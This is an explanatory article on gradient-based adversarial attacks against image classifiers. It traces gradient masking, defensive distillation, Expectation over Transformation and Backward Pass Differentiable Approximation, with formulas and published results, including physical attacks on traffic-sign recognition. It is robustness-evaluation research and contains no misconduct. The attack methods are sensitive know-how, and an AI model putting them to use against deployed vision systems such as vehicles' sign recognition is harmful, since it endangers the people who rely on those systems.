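# BPDA and Expectation over Transformation: gradient attacks on non-differentiable and randomised defences

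## Gradient attacks and the first defences that hid the gradient, to 2017

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) and Expectation over Transformation (EOT) are techniques for attacking machine-learning classifiers. Researchers use them mainly to test whether a proposed defence works. Both build on older attacks that compute a gradient, the rate at which the classifier's error changes with each part of the input, and use it to find a small change to the input that causes a mistake. Some defences leave an attacker without a usable gradient, because they contain a step with no useful derivative or because their behaviour varies randomly between runs. BPDA handles the first problem by using the derivative of a similar, smooth function, and EOT the second by averaging gradients over many random draws. Nearly all of this work concerns neural networks that classify images.

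### What an attack measures

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing such inputs in image classification. Let x be an image with true label y, and let c(x) be the label the model assigns. A changed image x′ is adversarial if c(x′) ≠ y and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

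Three definitions of the distance are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.031 amounts to about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in a stored image. Carlini and Wagner could make Inception v3, which sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes, output any label they chose with a much smaller change, by flipping only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

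An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the model must give the particular wrong label that the attacker chose. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that people who propose attacks therefore tend to report targeted results, while people who propose defences tend to report untargeted ones.

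A claim of robustness also depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may do. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. For randomised defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume that this attacker knows the distribution of the random draws at test time but not the draws themselves. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or works from a substitute model.

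Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack, and it is an upper bound on the model's true robustness. Suppose 600 of 1,000 test images have an adversarial example within the budget and 400 have none. A perfect attack would bring accuracy down to 40 per cent. An attack that finds only half of the 600 leaves it at 70 per cent, and the evaluator cannot tell from that figure that another 300 images are vulnerable. A better attack can only lower the number, as long as the evaluator keeps the earlier attack's successes. Carlini and Wagner describe proving a lower bound instead as sound but much more difficult, and they warn that the upper bound may be useless if the attack often fails.

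### The gradient and how one layer can remove it

A neural network is a chain of functions, each taking the output of the one before:

F(x) = fₙ( … f₂( f₁(x) ) )

Training uses a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the right label, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker holds the weights fixed and asks how L changes with the input x. The chain rule of calculus gives the answer as a product:

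∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … Jₙᵀ ∇L(F)

Here Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of layer i's outputs with respect to its inputs, and ∇L(F) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's final output. Backpropagation evaluates the product from the right, multiplying by one layer's derivatives at a time from the output layer back to the pixels.

The gradient is a product of the layers' Jacobians, so one zero or undefined factor makes it useless to an attacker. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image on. Pixels at 0.32 and 0.33 both become 0.3, so the slope there is zero. At 0.35 the output jumps, and the slope does not exist. The defence's Jacobian, J₁, is therefore zero almost everywhere, which makes the whole product zero whatever the later layers contain. Yet the classifier still responds to its input. Moving the pixel from 0.32 to 0.36 changes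 the value the network receives from 0.3 to 0.4.

Attack designers had the same problem in their own code. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner found that if an attack enforces this by clipping inside the function it optimises, the derivative is zero for any pixel that overshoots the limit, which gives gradient descent no indication that reducing the pixel would help. They replaced the clip with a smooth function, the hyperbolic tangent. Real images also need whole-number brightness levels. They ignored this while following the gradient, rounded at the end, and repaired any damage by searching neighbouring pixel values.

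The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Tramèr and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Madry and others. For an L∞ budget its update is

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(xᵢ, y) ) )

The attack starts from a random point within ε of the original image. At each step, the gradient gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the size, since under an L∞ limit the steepest permitted step moves all pixels by the same amount. The constant α sets the step size. Proj then clips each pixel back to within ε of its original value. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. If the gradient is exactly zero, neither attack moves the image, because the sign of zero is zero.

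The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change δ that produces a target label t. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f is zero or negative exactly when the model outputs t. The function f usually compares logits, the raw class scores that the last layer converts into probabilities. A binary search sets the constant c.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that large gradients make a model easy to attack, because small changes to the input then cause large changes in the output. Their defence set out to shrink the gradients. It relies on the softmax, the function that turns logits Z into probabilities, with an extra constant T called the temperature:

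pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it assigns to every training image. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels. The second network runs at T = 1 when in use.

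The first results for defensive distillation looked very strong. The test attack used derivatives to pick a few pixels and changed them by a large amount. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fell from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed on either set. The gradients had shrunk as intended, by factors of up to 10³⁰. At T = 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had a mean gradient smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰, against 8 images for the network without distillation. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

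The first break came the same month, when Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the tiny gradients to the size of the logits. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. In their measurements, the summed size of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the defender sets T back to 1, the softmax receives these large logits undivided. With two classes, a gap of 5 between the logits gives the less likely class a probability of about 0.007, while a gap of 500 gives it roughly 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so when every probability is rounded to exactly 0 or 1, the gradient through the softmax is zero.

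Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T again before taking the gradient. With that and two minor changes, the attack reached its target on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images, altering about 36 pixels on average, compared with 86 per cent and 45 pixels on a network without distillation. They concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned their changes to distilled networks, but it makes a large benefit from distillation unlikely.

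In the longer paper that followed in August, Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image they tried, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and under all three norms. Distillation pushed the adversarial examples somewhat further from the original images, raising the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The second increase is larger than their verdict of "almost no value" suggests, though it falls far short of the near-immunity in the 2015 figures. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

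### No adversarial example, or none that the gradient finds

An attack can fail on an image for two reasons, and the attacker's log shows the same failure for both. There may be no adversarial example within the budget, in which case the model is robust at that point. Or there may be many, but the gradient where the search begins does not point towards them.

Multiplying all of a trained classifier's logits by 100 does not change which logit is largest, so every image keeps its label and every adversarial example remains. But the softmax now saturates and the gradient vanishes, so a standard attack fails and the model appears robust. Distillation also retrains the network, but the rescaling of its logits accounts for much of its apparent success.

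The 2015 paper correctly defined robustness as the average size of the smallest change that alters the label, but Papernot and colleagues could measure only the change that one attack found. By that measure, the average share of an MNIST image that an attacker had to alter rose from 1.55 to 14.08 per cent. The July attack needed to alter 4.7 per cent. Carlini and Wagner concluded that when an attack fails against a new defence, the designer should find out why, because the reason may be superficial.

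### Gradient masking and attacks through a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), a group that included four of the five people behind distillation, introduced the general term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. It refers to techniques that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example was to replace a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by the most similar training examples and has no gradient to follow. They noted that such a classifier often still fails on adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of itself.

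Papernot and colleagues' attack did not use the target's gradient. The attacker asks the target model to label a small set of inputs, for instance ten images of each digit, and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then uses the substitute's derivatives to find the directions in which its output varies most, creates new inputs along those directions, and has the target label them for further training. After a few rounds, the substitute's decision boundaries approximate the target's. The attacker then runs an ordinary gradient attack on the substitute, whose weights are known, and submits the results to the target. This works because adversarial examples for one model often fool another that performs the same task, a property called transferability. Papernot and colleagues offered a partial explanation: the signs of the two models' gradients agree far more often than expected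 by chance.

A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24 per cent of the images made in this way. Digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19 and 88.94 per cent after only 800 queries, though these two tests allowed changes of 0.3, nearly a third of the full brightness range. In principle, the method could also attack targets that had no derivative. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended it to targets such as support vector machines and decision trees. Trees were the hardest to imitate. In the tests by Papernot and colleagues, a basic substitute network matched about 63 per cent of a tree's labels, compared with 78 to 82 per cent for the other kinds of model.

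Papernot and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method failed when they ran it directly on distilled networks, but succeeded at every temperature they tried when they ran it on an undistilled substitute and transferred the results. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so when the direct attack does worse, the fault lies with the attack. The transferred attack also did better against a network trained on small single-step adversarial examples, of size 0.15. At an attack size of 0.4, it succeeded on 71.25 per cent of inputs, compared with 43.29 per cent for the direct attack.

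Attacks transferred from a substitute model can expose masking, but they do not always measure robustness accurately. When the training examples had size 0.3 instead, the direct attack at size 0.4 succeeded on 29.56 per cent of inputs and the transferred attack on only 10.30 per cent, so relying on transfer alone would have greatly overstated that model's robustness.

*Extending Defensive Distillation* (May 2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method, links the failure to gradient masking and transferability, and proposes a variant to address both. Still, according to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences in 2017 were evaluated against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence.

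The gradient had also been easy to restore under distillation, because the softmax is smooth and only its scale was wrong, so dividing by a known constant was enough. This does not work on a defence that rounds its input or transforms it at random. Athalye and colleagues later called gradient masking that follows from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients", whether the gradients are shattered, stochastic, or vanishing or exploding.

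## Expectation over Transformation, 2017

A defence that transforms its input at random gives the attacker a different gradient on every run. The standard solution, Expectation over Transformation, came from separate work on making adversarial examples that still fool a classifier when captured by a camera.

### Adversarial images seen from another angle

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. The classifier still mislabelled a large fraction of them, although the researchers had not adapted the images for the camera. The conditions were mild, however. They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, then used QR codes in the corners to warp each picture back into a square of the original size, which removed much of the effect of distance and angle.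 To measure how often printing and photography undid the attack, they defined the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after a transformation.

A year later, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) applied the same measure to stop signs in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They altered photographs of 100 signs to fool YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene, then printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. For an iterative gradient attack, the destruction rate was 32 per cent at half a metre and 86 per cent at a metre and a half. They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. Lu and colleagues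 argued that a majority vote over the frames would protect a car, because a car's camera captures a sign many times as the car approaches. They asked whether anyone could construct examples that are adversarial under most viewing conditions, and expected adversarial examples to become "a curiosity with little practical impact" if no one could.

Their evidence on distance is limited. At a metre and a half, YOLO detected only 28 of the 100 unaltered signs, so the 86 per cent figure rests on 28 cases. In another test, a single-step attack on a traffic-sign classifier worked better from further away, with the destruction rate falling from 70 to 22 per cent. Lu and colleagues attribute this to that perturbation's coarser pattern. Their results do support the claim that each perturbation worked best at some particular distance, which is unsurprising because the attacks had optimised every image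 for a single view.

Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post that OpenAI published the following week, confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are brittle. Enlarging one adversarial photograph of a cat by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" more probable than the attacker's label, "desktop computer". That adds little more than half a pixel to the width of a 299-pixel image, the usual input size for Inception v3. A slight rotation had the same effect on a cat image from labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), which the network had classified as guacamole. Athalye's post also answered the question about viewing conditions, with a single image that fooled the network across a range of scales and rotations.

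### The objective

The method behind that image appeared in a short paper by Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary targeted attack searches for an image to which the classifier gives a high probability of the target label. EOT searches for an image whose randomly transformed versions receive a high probability on average. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok, in the expanded version of the paper, choose the altered image x′ to maximise

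E_{t∼T}[ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) ] − λ · E_{t∼T}[ d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

T is a probability distribution over the transformations that the attacker expects between the image and the classifier, for instance rotations of up to 22.5 degrees combined with small changes in brightness. The transformation t is a single draw from T, so t(x′) is the altered image that reaches the classifier. P(ŷ | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label ŷ, and E is the average over draws of t.

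The logarithm heavily penalises views in which the target probability is very low. Suppose one candidate image gets a target probability of 0.9 in nine views out of ten and 0.001 in the tenth, while another gets 0.6 in all ten. The first has the higher average probability, 0.81 against 0.6, but its average logarithm is lower, −0.79 against −0.51, so the second image scores higher on the attack's objective. A high average still does not guarantee success in every view.

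The second term keeps the change small. The distance d compares the altered and original images after the same transformation has been applied to both, because that is what an observer sees. This matters a good deal for a solid object, because the attacker edits the paint on its surface but an observer sees only pictures of the object. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues measured d as Euclidean distance in LAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look roughly equally different to the eye. The constant λ sets how much of the attack's success is traded for a less visible change. The short paper had no such term and instead capped the change to each pixel, as PGD normally does, at 0.05.

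### Estimating the gradient by sampling

To maximise the objective by gradient ascent, the attacker needs the gradient of an average over infinitely many transformations. If T contained only three transformations, all equally likely, the average would be three terms added together and divided by three, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. With a continuous range of angles the sum becomes an integral, and the derivative may move inside it under conditions that most smooth transformations meet. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) cites the usual justifications, the dominated convergence theorem and Leibniz's rule. Roughly, they require a single bound with a finite average on the size of the derivatives. Then

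∇ E_{t∼T}[ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) ] = E_{t∼T}[ ∇ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ log P(ŷ | tᵢ(x′))

where t₁ to tₙ are random draws from T. The equality turns the gradient of an average into an average of gradients, and the attacker can estimate any average by sampling. The distance term works in the same way.

At each step, the attack draws n new transformations, applies each one to the current image, runs the classifier on the results and backpropagates to the untransformed pixels. It then averages the n gradients, takes a step and restores the image to the permitted range.

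The backward pass must go through the transformation as well as the classifier. By the chain rule, each gradient in the sum is Jₜᵀ times the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, where Jₜ is the matrix of derivatives of t. If t rotates the image by ten degrees, the classifier's gradient is given for pixel positions in the rotated image, and multiplying by Jₜᵀ maps it back to positions in the original so that the attack changes the right pixels.

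Athalye and Sutskever showed why EOT should sample transformations from the whole range. They tried to alter a photograph of a tabby cat so that Inception v3 would label it "oil filter" at any zoom from 1× to 5×. Plain PGD produced an image that worked only at 1×. They then ran PGD against five copies of the classifier at once, each with a different fixed zoom of 1×, 2×, 3×, 4× or 5×. The resulting image worked at those five zoom levels but failed at others in the range. EOT, which drew zoom levels at random from the full range, produced an image that worked throughout.

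Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, made a similar change to an earlier attack on traffic signs. The earlier attack fixed its set of random transformations before the optimisation began. They drew a new batch at every step, so 3,000 steps covered 3,000 times as many transformations. With this change, batches of 32 gave much the same results as batches of 256 and took far less computation.

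The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but any one estimate can be far off. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so what matters to it is how often the sign is correct. Suppose that one pixel's gradient varies across the transformations with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and follows a Gaussian distribution. The attacker wants the sign of the mean, which is positive. *Dissecting Adam*, a paper on the noisy gradients used in training, gives the formula for a single noisy gradient. For an average of n independent draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ, *Dissecting Adam* (2017) leads to

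probability of the correct sign = ½ + ½ erf( |μ|√n / (σ√2) )

where erf is the error function, a standard function for Gaussian probabilities. One draw has the correct sign about 58 per cent of the time, scarcely better than tossing a coin. Averaging 20 draws leaves the mean at 0.2 but reduces the standard deviation to about 0.22, and the sign is then correct about 81 per cent of the time. With 100 draws the standard deviation is 0.1, the mean lies two standard deviations above zero, and the figure is about 98 per cent. Halving the noise takes four times as many draws, and each draw costs a forward and a backward pass through the network.

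An attack can still make progress with poor gradient estimates. A pixel that moves the right way 58 per cent of the time advances about 0.16 of a step on average, and over many small steps some of the errors cancel. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) measures how noisy a randomised defence makes the attacker's gradient, partly by the share of signs on which individual gradients agree with their mean.

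### Rendering a solid object

Rotation and rescaling of a flat image are easy to differentiate because each output pixel is a weighted average of a few input pixels, with weights that depend only on the angle and scale. Rendering a solid object seems harder to differentiate, because the renderer must determine which parts of the surface face the camera, and those parts can change abruptly as the object turns.

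Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues avoided the difficulty by leaving the shape alone and altering only the texture, the flat image that wraps around the object's surface. For a fixed pose, changing the texture has no effect on which points are visible. Each pixel of the rendered picture is then a weighted average of a few texture points, or else shows the background, and the whole rendering takes the form

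t(x) = Mx + b

Here x is the texture as a list of numbers, M contains the weights for that pose, and b contains whatever does not depend on the texture, such as the background. If a rendered pixel falls halfway between two texture points with values 0.2 and 0.6, its value is 0.4, and raising the first point by 0.1 raises the pixel by 0.05.

The derivative of Mx + b with respect to x is M, so the backward pass only has to multiply the gradient at the rendered pixels by Mᵀ, which passes it back to the texture points those pixels show. Points on the far side of the object in a given pose have zero weight and receive their gradient from other sampled poses. The attack doesn't need a derivative with respect to the pose, because it samples the pose at random rather than optimising it. Lighting changes fit the same form, since they multiply the pixel values by a constant or add a constant to them.

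### Photographs, simulated objects and printed objects

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues ran EOT against Inception v3 in three settings. They measured what they call adversariality, the share of views in which the classifier's top prediction is the attacker's target label.

| | Flat photographs | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 ImageNet images | 200 pairs of object and target label | A turtle and a baseball |
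| Rotation in T | Up to 22.5° either way | Any | Any |
| Size or distance in T | Scale 0.9 to 1.4 | Camera at 2.5 to 3.0 units | Camera at 2.5 to 3.0 units |
| Brightness in T | Up to 0.05 added or subtracted | No change | Up to 0.15 added or subtracted, and multiplied by 0.5 to 2 |
| Test views of each example | 1,000 random transformations | 100 random renderings | 100 photographs |
| Views given the target label | 96.4 per cent on average | 83.4 per cent on average | Turtle 82, baseball 59 |

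The target for the turtle was "rifle" and for the baseball "espresso". For these two objects, T also varied each colour channel separately and added random noise, to cover printing errors. Even a good commercial 3D printer reproduced colours noticeably less accurately than an ordinary laser printer did on paper. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues included a rough range of colour errors in T, rather than modelling the printer precisely, and searched for a texture that worked across the whole range.

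The drop from 96.4 per cent for flat photographs to 83.4 per cent for solid objects does not measure the effect of the third dimension alone, because T allowed any rotation of an object but only 22.5 degrees for a photograph. An object seen from behind also shows a different part of its texture, so the attack has to make every side adversarial.

The printed objects are the best evidence on Lu and colleagues' question, but there are only two of them. The researchers photographed each object while walking around it and moving it, and they say they did not choose the viewpoints at random, so the success rates of 82 and 59 per cent apply only to those photographs. labsix had announced that the network classified the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso at every angle. The paper's counts do not support this, especially for the baseball.

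In most of the views where the classifier did not rank the target label first, it still gave a wrong label, so these views would count as successes for an untargeted attack. The wrong label was often close to the target. For the turtle, the most common label after "rifle" was "revolver", followed by "holster". The classifier often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery".

To fool a classifier across more views, the same pixels must satisfy more conditions at once, and Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that wider distributions of transformations required larger perturbations. Some of their examples look identical to the originals, while others are visibly altered. A distribution can also be too wide for any perturbation to work. For example, if t replaces every pixel with a random value, the classifier's input no longer depends on the attacker's image.

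Attacks on road scenes also needed large perturbations. Lu, Sibai and Fabry were among the researchers who had seen no need to worry about adversarial examples, but by December 2017 they had made printed objects that fooled two standard detectors. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), reports that fooling a detector across a whole video sequence required large perturbations. Morgulis and colleagues later fooled the traffic-sign recognition system of a production car in drive-by tests, and also needed fairly strong perturbations. They restricted the changes to shades of grey, which a driver might take for wear or sun damage.

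### From the camera to a randomised defence

The EOT objective applies to a defender's random transformations as well as a camera's. A defender who randomly rotates, crops or rescales each input before classifying it is also applying a transformation t drawn from some distribution T. The expanded 2018 paper therefore concluded that defences based on randomly transforming the input are not secure. In their study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues then used the same identity against published defences, replacing the log-probability with the classifier's output f(t(x)). They also applied the idea to networks that make random choices internally.

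Attacking a randomised defence is in one respect easier than making a printed turtle, for which the attacker has to guess the lighting and viewing angles. A white-box attacker knows the defence's T exactly, but not the particular draws. The perturbation budget also applies to the image the attacker submits, before the defence transforms it, so the attack can drop the second term of the objective and use an ordinary limit ε.

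The two uses of EOT are similar enough to share one software implementation. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, describe an open-source library from IBM that implements EOT as a wrapper around a classifier. The wrapper averages predictions and gradients over a chosen number of random transformations, and any gradient attack can then run on the wrapped classifier. They list both deliberate defences and physical conditions as reasons to use the wrapper.

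EOT needs transformations that the attacker can sample and differentiate. An attacker can sample from a real printer and camera but can't differentiate through them, so the 2017 attacks used simulated transformations. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, argue that covering unknown distortions with a range of simulated ones makes the perturbation larger. Instead, they printed and photographed the image at every step and computed the gradient as if the printer and camera had returned it unchanged, which is a form of BPDA. With perturbations limited to 4 brightness levels out of 255, the classifier labelled none of their six test images correctly, compared with three when they attacked the digital images with PGD and then printed the results. They used one printer and one phone pointed at a sheet of paper, which is a much easier setting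 than a turtle seen from all sides.

A defender can also choose a random transformation that has no useful derivative. To exchange the derivative and the average, *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) requires the quantity inside the average to change continuously with the input for every draw. Suppose a defence adds a random offset between −0.05 and 0.05 to each pixel and then rounds to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.32 becomes 0.3 in four draws out of five and 0.4 in the fifth, which averages 0.32. At 0.33 the average is 0.33. The average output therefore has a slope of 1, which an attacker could use. But within each draw the rounding step has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so averaging the slopes from any number of draws also gives zero.

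## Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation in 2018 to attack defences such as rounding, where averaging cannot recover a gradient. The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass, then uses the derivative of a similar, smooth function on the backward pass. In the same paper, they sorted obfuscated gradients into three kinds and matched each to a way to attack it.

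### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Obfuscated gradients come from a defence's design, unlike the gradient masking that arises when a network learns weights whose gradients point in unhelpful directions.

| Kind | What the defence does | The attacker's gradient | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Includes a step that is non-differentiable or numerically unstable | Missing, zero or wrong | BPDA |
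| Stochastic | Transforms the input at random, or makes random choices inside the network | Different on every run | EOT |
| Vanishing or exploding | Runs a network many times, feeding each output into the next run | Close to zero, or extremely large | Reparameterisation |

Rounding obviously shatters the gradient, but numerical instability can do so without the designer noticing. Tramèr and colleagues examined a 2019 defence whose code in effect applied log(exp(y)) to the network's outputs. Mathematically, this changes nothing, but if y is −110, 32-bit arithmetic rounds exp(y) to zero. Backpropagation must then multiply 1/0 by 0, which is undefined. A defence can also shatter gradients when every operation is differentiable, if following them does not lead to a high loss overall.

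Vanishing and exploding gradients come from multiplying many derivatives together. If a defence runs fifty rounds of computation and each round halves the derivative, it shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If each round multiplies the derivative by 1.5, it grows by a factor of more than 600 million.

One defence can have several of these problems, and an attacker can then combine the remedies. A remedy can also work on a problem other than the one the table pairs it with. For example, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against a defence with vanishing gradients, because replacing the defence's whole loop on the backward pass avoids differentiating through it.

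### Reparameterisation

Suppose that a defence g runs an optimisation loop to turn the input x into a cleaned image, which a classifier f then labels. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h such that

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The defence leaves every output of h unchanged, so if the attacker searches only images of the form x = h(z), then f(g(x)) = f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)). This last expression doesn't contain the loop, so the attacker can search over z with ordinary gradients through f and h, keeping h(z) close to the original image.

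As a simple case, suppose g moves any point in the plane, in many small steps, to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. The function h(z) = (cos z, sin z) produces only points already on the circle, which g does not move, so the attacker can ignore the steps and vary the angle z. In a real defence, the circle corresponds to the set of realistic images that a generative model can produce, and h can be that model.

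The method works only if some output of h within the budget is adversarial and if g leaves the outputs of h unchanged. The second condition failed for Defense-GAN, which searches for the generator output nearest to the input. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs, and a perfect search would have returned them unchanged. The actual search is approximate and alters even images that the generator produced, so they built a second attack with BPDA.

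### The straight-through estimator

BPDA adapts a method for training neural networks, where zero derivatives cause the same difficulty. A neuron that outputs 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, so backpropagation cannot adjust the weights that feed it. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu et al., 2019) traces the method to the perceptron, a single-layer network from the 1950s. The perceptron's learning rule in effect replaces the threshold's derivative with that of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1.

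Geoffrey Hinton proposed the same substitution for networks with several layers in an online lecture in 2012. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named it the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), because the gradient at the neuron's output passes straight through to its input. They wrote that the estimator is clearly biased, and that it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons but is not guaranteed to with more hidden layers.

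The straight-through estimator nevertheless had the lowest test error of seven methods in a small MNIST experiment by Bengio and colleagues, at 1.39 per cent against 1.60 per cent for the next best. Their network used hard random gates to switch hidden units on and off. They also tried multiplying the gradient by the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped version of the threshold, but this gave worse results than passing the gradient through unchanged.

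Researchers training networks with very low-precision arithmetic then adopted the estimator, often with other substitute functions. For a function that outputs −1 or 1, a common substitute has a slope of 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere.

*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) used the straight-through estimator to run gradient attacks on networks whose hidden layers had only −1 or 1 as weights and activations. Against the fast gradient sign method with changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, the largest plain binary network kept 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 17 per cent for a full-precision network. But a binary network with an extra scaling factor, which offset the larger activations that binarisation produces, kept only 16 per cent. Galloway and colleagues compared the plain network's apparent robustness to that of defensive distillation.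 The straight-through estimator provides a gradient for the non-differentiable step, but it does not remove other causes of gradient masking in the same network.

### Attacks on smoothed copies of a defence, 2017

Two other attacks from 2017 were similar to BPDA. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked a defence that rounds an image's pixels to fewer brightness levels. They ran the optimiser on the same network without the rounding. After each optimiser step, they rounded the current image and checked whether the defended network misclassified it. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

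The attack succeeded on every image when the defence reduced MNIST digits to two brightness levels, but the average L2 distance rose from 1.38 without rounding to 3.86. It also succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with eight levels, where the distance rose from 0.214 to 0.945. He and colleagues said that the method was not guaranteed to succeed, since it relied on "the optimizer stumbling across images" that remained adversarial after rounding. They also tried sampling already rounded images from adjustable probability distributions. This gave the optimiser gradients through the rounding but roughly doubled the distance on the two-level digits, to about 7.5.

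Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, made a much closer copy of their target. Several defences had compressed each image as a JPEG file and decompressed it again, in the hope of discarding the perturbation. Most of this process is easy to differentiate. Converting the colours, averaging neighbouring colour values and splitting each 8 × 8 block into frequencies are all linear operations, apart from added constants. The obstacle is the next step, which divides each frequency value by a constant and rounds the result to a whole number. Shin and Song replaced the rounding with

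round(x) + (x − round(x))³

For x = 2.4 this gives 2 + 0.4³ = 2.064, while true rounding gives 2. The approximation is always within 0.125 of the rounded value, whereas x itself can be 0.5 away. The approximation's slope is 3(x − round(x))², which is positive everywhere except at whole numbers.

Shin and Song ran the attack on a network with this approximate JPEG and tested the resulting images with a real JPEG encoder. Their targeted attack allowed changes of up to 7 brightness levels out of 255. Under strong compression, it succeeded on 0.1 per cent of images when it ignored the compression and 64.5 per cent when it used gradients through the approximation. The latter images were too specialised to work well on an undefended network, where only 1.3 per cent succeeded. Combining gradients from three compression levels and an uncompressed copy, much as EOT does with random transformations,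 raised success to 69.1 per cent under strong compression and 97.2 per cent with none.

### The identity as stand-in

He and colleagues, like Shin and Song, used their smooth substitute for both passes while computing gradients. BPDA keeps the real defence on the forward pass. The simplest version covers defences that clean up the image before an ordinary classifier f receives it, for instance by removing noise. Such a defence g is meant to change an ordinary image very little, so g(x) ≈ x, and Athalye and colleagues replaced its derivative with that of the identity. At an image x̂, this gives

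∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker runs x̂ through the defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to x̂ as if the defence were not there. An earlier attack by He and colleagues computed the gradient at the uncleaned image, where an ordinary classifier may behave quite differently.

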